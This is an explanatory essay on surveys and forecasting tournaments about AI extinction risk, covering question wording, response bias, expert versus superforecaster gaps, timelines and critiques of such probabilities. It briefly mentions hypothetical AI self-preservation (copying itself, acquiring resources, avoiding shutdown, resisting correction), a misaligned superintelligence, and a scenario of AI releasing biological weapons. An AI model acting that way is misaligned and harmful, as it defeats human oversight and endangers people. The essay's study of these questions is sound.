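Small changes in wording affect experts' answers. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI risk. The median answer was 5% when the question was how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment at any time. It was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. These answers are inconsistent, because loss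 of control is only one way AI could end or disempower humanity and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

Naming a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This can lead people to judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Most of their subjects judged a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

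Wording affects forecasts of AI progress even more. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so respondents could answer without agreeing on what intelligence is. As a group, researchers saw an even chance of reaching it by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Other respondents forecast when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Their answer was 2116, 69 years later, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

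It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace says that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. A headline that reports these answers as a "risk of extinction" is therefore misleading.

### Who answers, and what worries them

About 15% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how common worry is. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers think the risk is at least 10%, and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 54 of the 136 respondents, or about 40%, would be worried,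 although the true share is 18%.

Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners cannot be the source of that figure. People who find the subject silly might still ignore any survey about the future of AI, and Grace concedes that this kind of bias is hard to eliminate.

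Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. A University College London survey avoided this by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers who answered named existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) adds that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before companies released reasoning models, and only about 4% of those invited took part.

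The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about other problems and still think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The London survey shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers think about at work, and Grace's shows that most of them will not rule it out. Neither survey shows what researchers think should be done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% might reasonably agree with them.

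Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that researchers are calm because they have not studied the question. It cites a survey by Severin Field in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about these ideas, so the finding doesn't show that learning about them makes people worry. In Grace's survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk than others did.

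### A tournament and an attempt to agree

AI researchers know how the systems work, but that does not make them good at predicting the systems' effects on the world. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also asks superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then revised them after discussing them in teams. In the results, which Karger and colleagues published in 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

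The tournament gives little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' or the experts' estimate of extinction risk. The superforecasters had proved their skill on ordinary politics and economics, but in this tournament they badly underestimated AI. They expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The institute later found no relationship between how well participants did on such short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

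Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then tried to find out why such people disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they brought together 22 people in 2023 for several weeks of reading, discussion and forecasting. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

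The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened. These estimates have to be consistent. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20% and sees a 40% chance of an alarming discovery that would raise her estimate to 32%. If nobody makes the discovery, she should lower her estimate to 12%, because 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 12% = 20%.

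One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that settling it would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The sceptics expected change to come slowly and people to respond as problems appeared, and they wanted strong evidence before accepting such an unusual prediction. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about how a more capable system would behave.

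The groups were closer on a broader question. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong and how badly. In the forecasts for 2100, only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted as existential, so the sceptics' 0.12% excludes the chance that humanity prospers but permanently loses control to machines.

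### Whether the dispute is about a word

The 22 participants shared a definition of "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that somebody would build it by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 160, which suggests that the two sides were not simply disagreeing about what "intelligence" means.

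The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025, uses public arguments to address the same question. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into premises, and another model compared their versions and settled on one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added any premises the guest had left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

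Koçak and colleagues found 7,526 contradictory pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Definitions made up 5% to 6% of the premises and roughly 4% of the root disagreements, so the guests disagreed over definitions no more often than expected by chance. Forecasts, by contrast, made up about 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements.

The method can detect disputes about definitions. On AI companions, Koçak and colleagues found that guests argued about what counts as a real relationship, although there were too few arguments to be sure that definitions mattered more than chance would predict. On existential risk, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. The most common optimistic argument was that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.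 That argument is much less convincing now, because many of the interviews took place years before AI began solving famous problems in mathematics.

But the 4% is probably too low. The study includes Andreessen's argument that the feared machine is a contradiction. That argument depends largely on what "intelligence" means, but the models labelled its premise as a fact. Similarly, somebody who thinks that real intelligence includes moral reflection will predict that a superintelligence would spare us, so a difference over the definition can look like a disagreement about causes. Koçak and colleagues say that the differences include "underlying conceptualizations of intelligence and control".

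The meaning of "intelligence" therefore affects the debate mainly by shaping what people expect a capable machine to do. A shared definition would stop them from talking past each other, but they still would not know whether training produces dangerous goals or whether institutions would respond in time. The agreement about powerful AI comes from only 22 people, but it is better evidence for this than the podcast study because they had weeks to clear up misunderstandings.

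### How soon

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly polls a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of whether and when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that this would happen by the end of the century. Assuming that it does, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

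Panel members also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037. At the time, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half that reliably. By December 2026, leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They may have succeeded less than 80% of the time, but the public's date already looks far too late.

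The superforecasters in this panel expected AI to advance slightly faster than the experts did, while those in the 2022 tournament were much less worried about extinction than experts were. These were different panels, but the results suggest that expecting slow progress is not the main reason superforecasters are less worried.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is harder than the panel's, but they expect it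 about 20 years sooner.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This estimate is more recent than anything the panel could consider in the spring, and it bears directly on the feedback that Good described. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, trace leading researchers' expectation of enormous change to the same idea. But the forecast depends on the speed-up continuing, and members of the project have already moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A date for superhuman AI also doesn't show how likely catastrophe is. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought powerful AI very likely and still saw little danger.

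### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker thinks probabilities that AI will wipe out humanity are not worth stating, and calls them "moods with decimal points". His examples include an estimate of between one in five and one in three from Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In the worst ending of that scenario, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way weather forecasts can be checked. A forecaster who says "20% chance of rain" on 100 days can see whether it rained on about 20 of them, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record that a forecast of it was correct.

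The most striking evidence for Pinker's side is an experiment that Karger and colleagues ran alongside their tournament. They told some people the odds of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than the usual ones. Grace replies that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. The second point is fair for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but it does little to defend polls of the general public.

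Even careful forecasters can misreport what people meant. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panel to predict what share of members would later choose each of three scenarios describing AI progress, but reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It corrected the report after readers objected.

People who don't give a number usually use a phrase, which can hide even more. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Without numbers, the worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 study might both have called catastrophe "unlikely but possible", which would have hidden how far apart they were.

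AI Impacts gives two further reasons for collecting guesses. The surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and governments have to act before anyone can measure the risk. A government that lets companies train ever more capable systems without checks is acting as if the danger is small, even if it never states a figure. Grace adds that the exact figures deserve little trust and are a better reason to study the danger urgently than to act on a precise percentage.

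Forecasters can also rely somewhat less on mood and more on evidence by breaking the question into parts that they can score, such as whether AI will speed up its own development or whether a model will resist correction in a realistic test. The tournament's mathematics question shows that this works, because it exposed a serious error within three years. For the parts that nobody can score yet, an estimate's order of magnitude is more informative than its exact value. The sceptics' 0.12% is 400 times Compton's limit of about three in a million, though it sounds tiny beside 20%.
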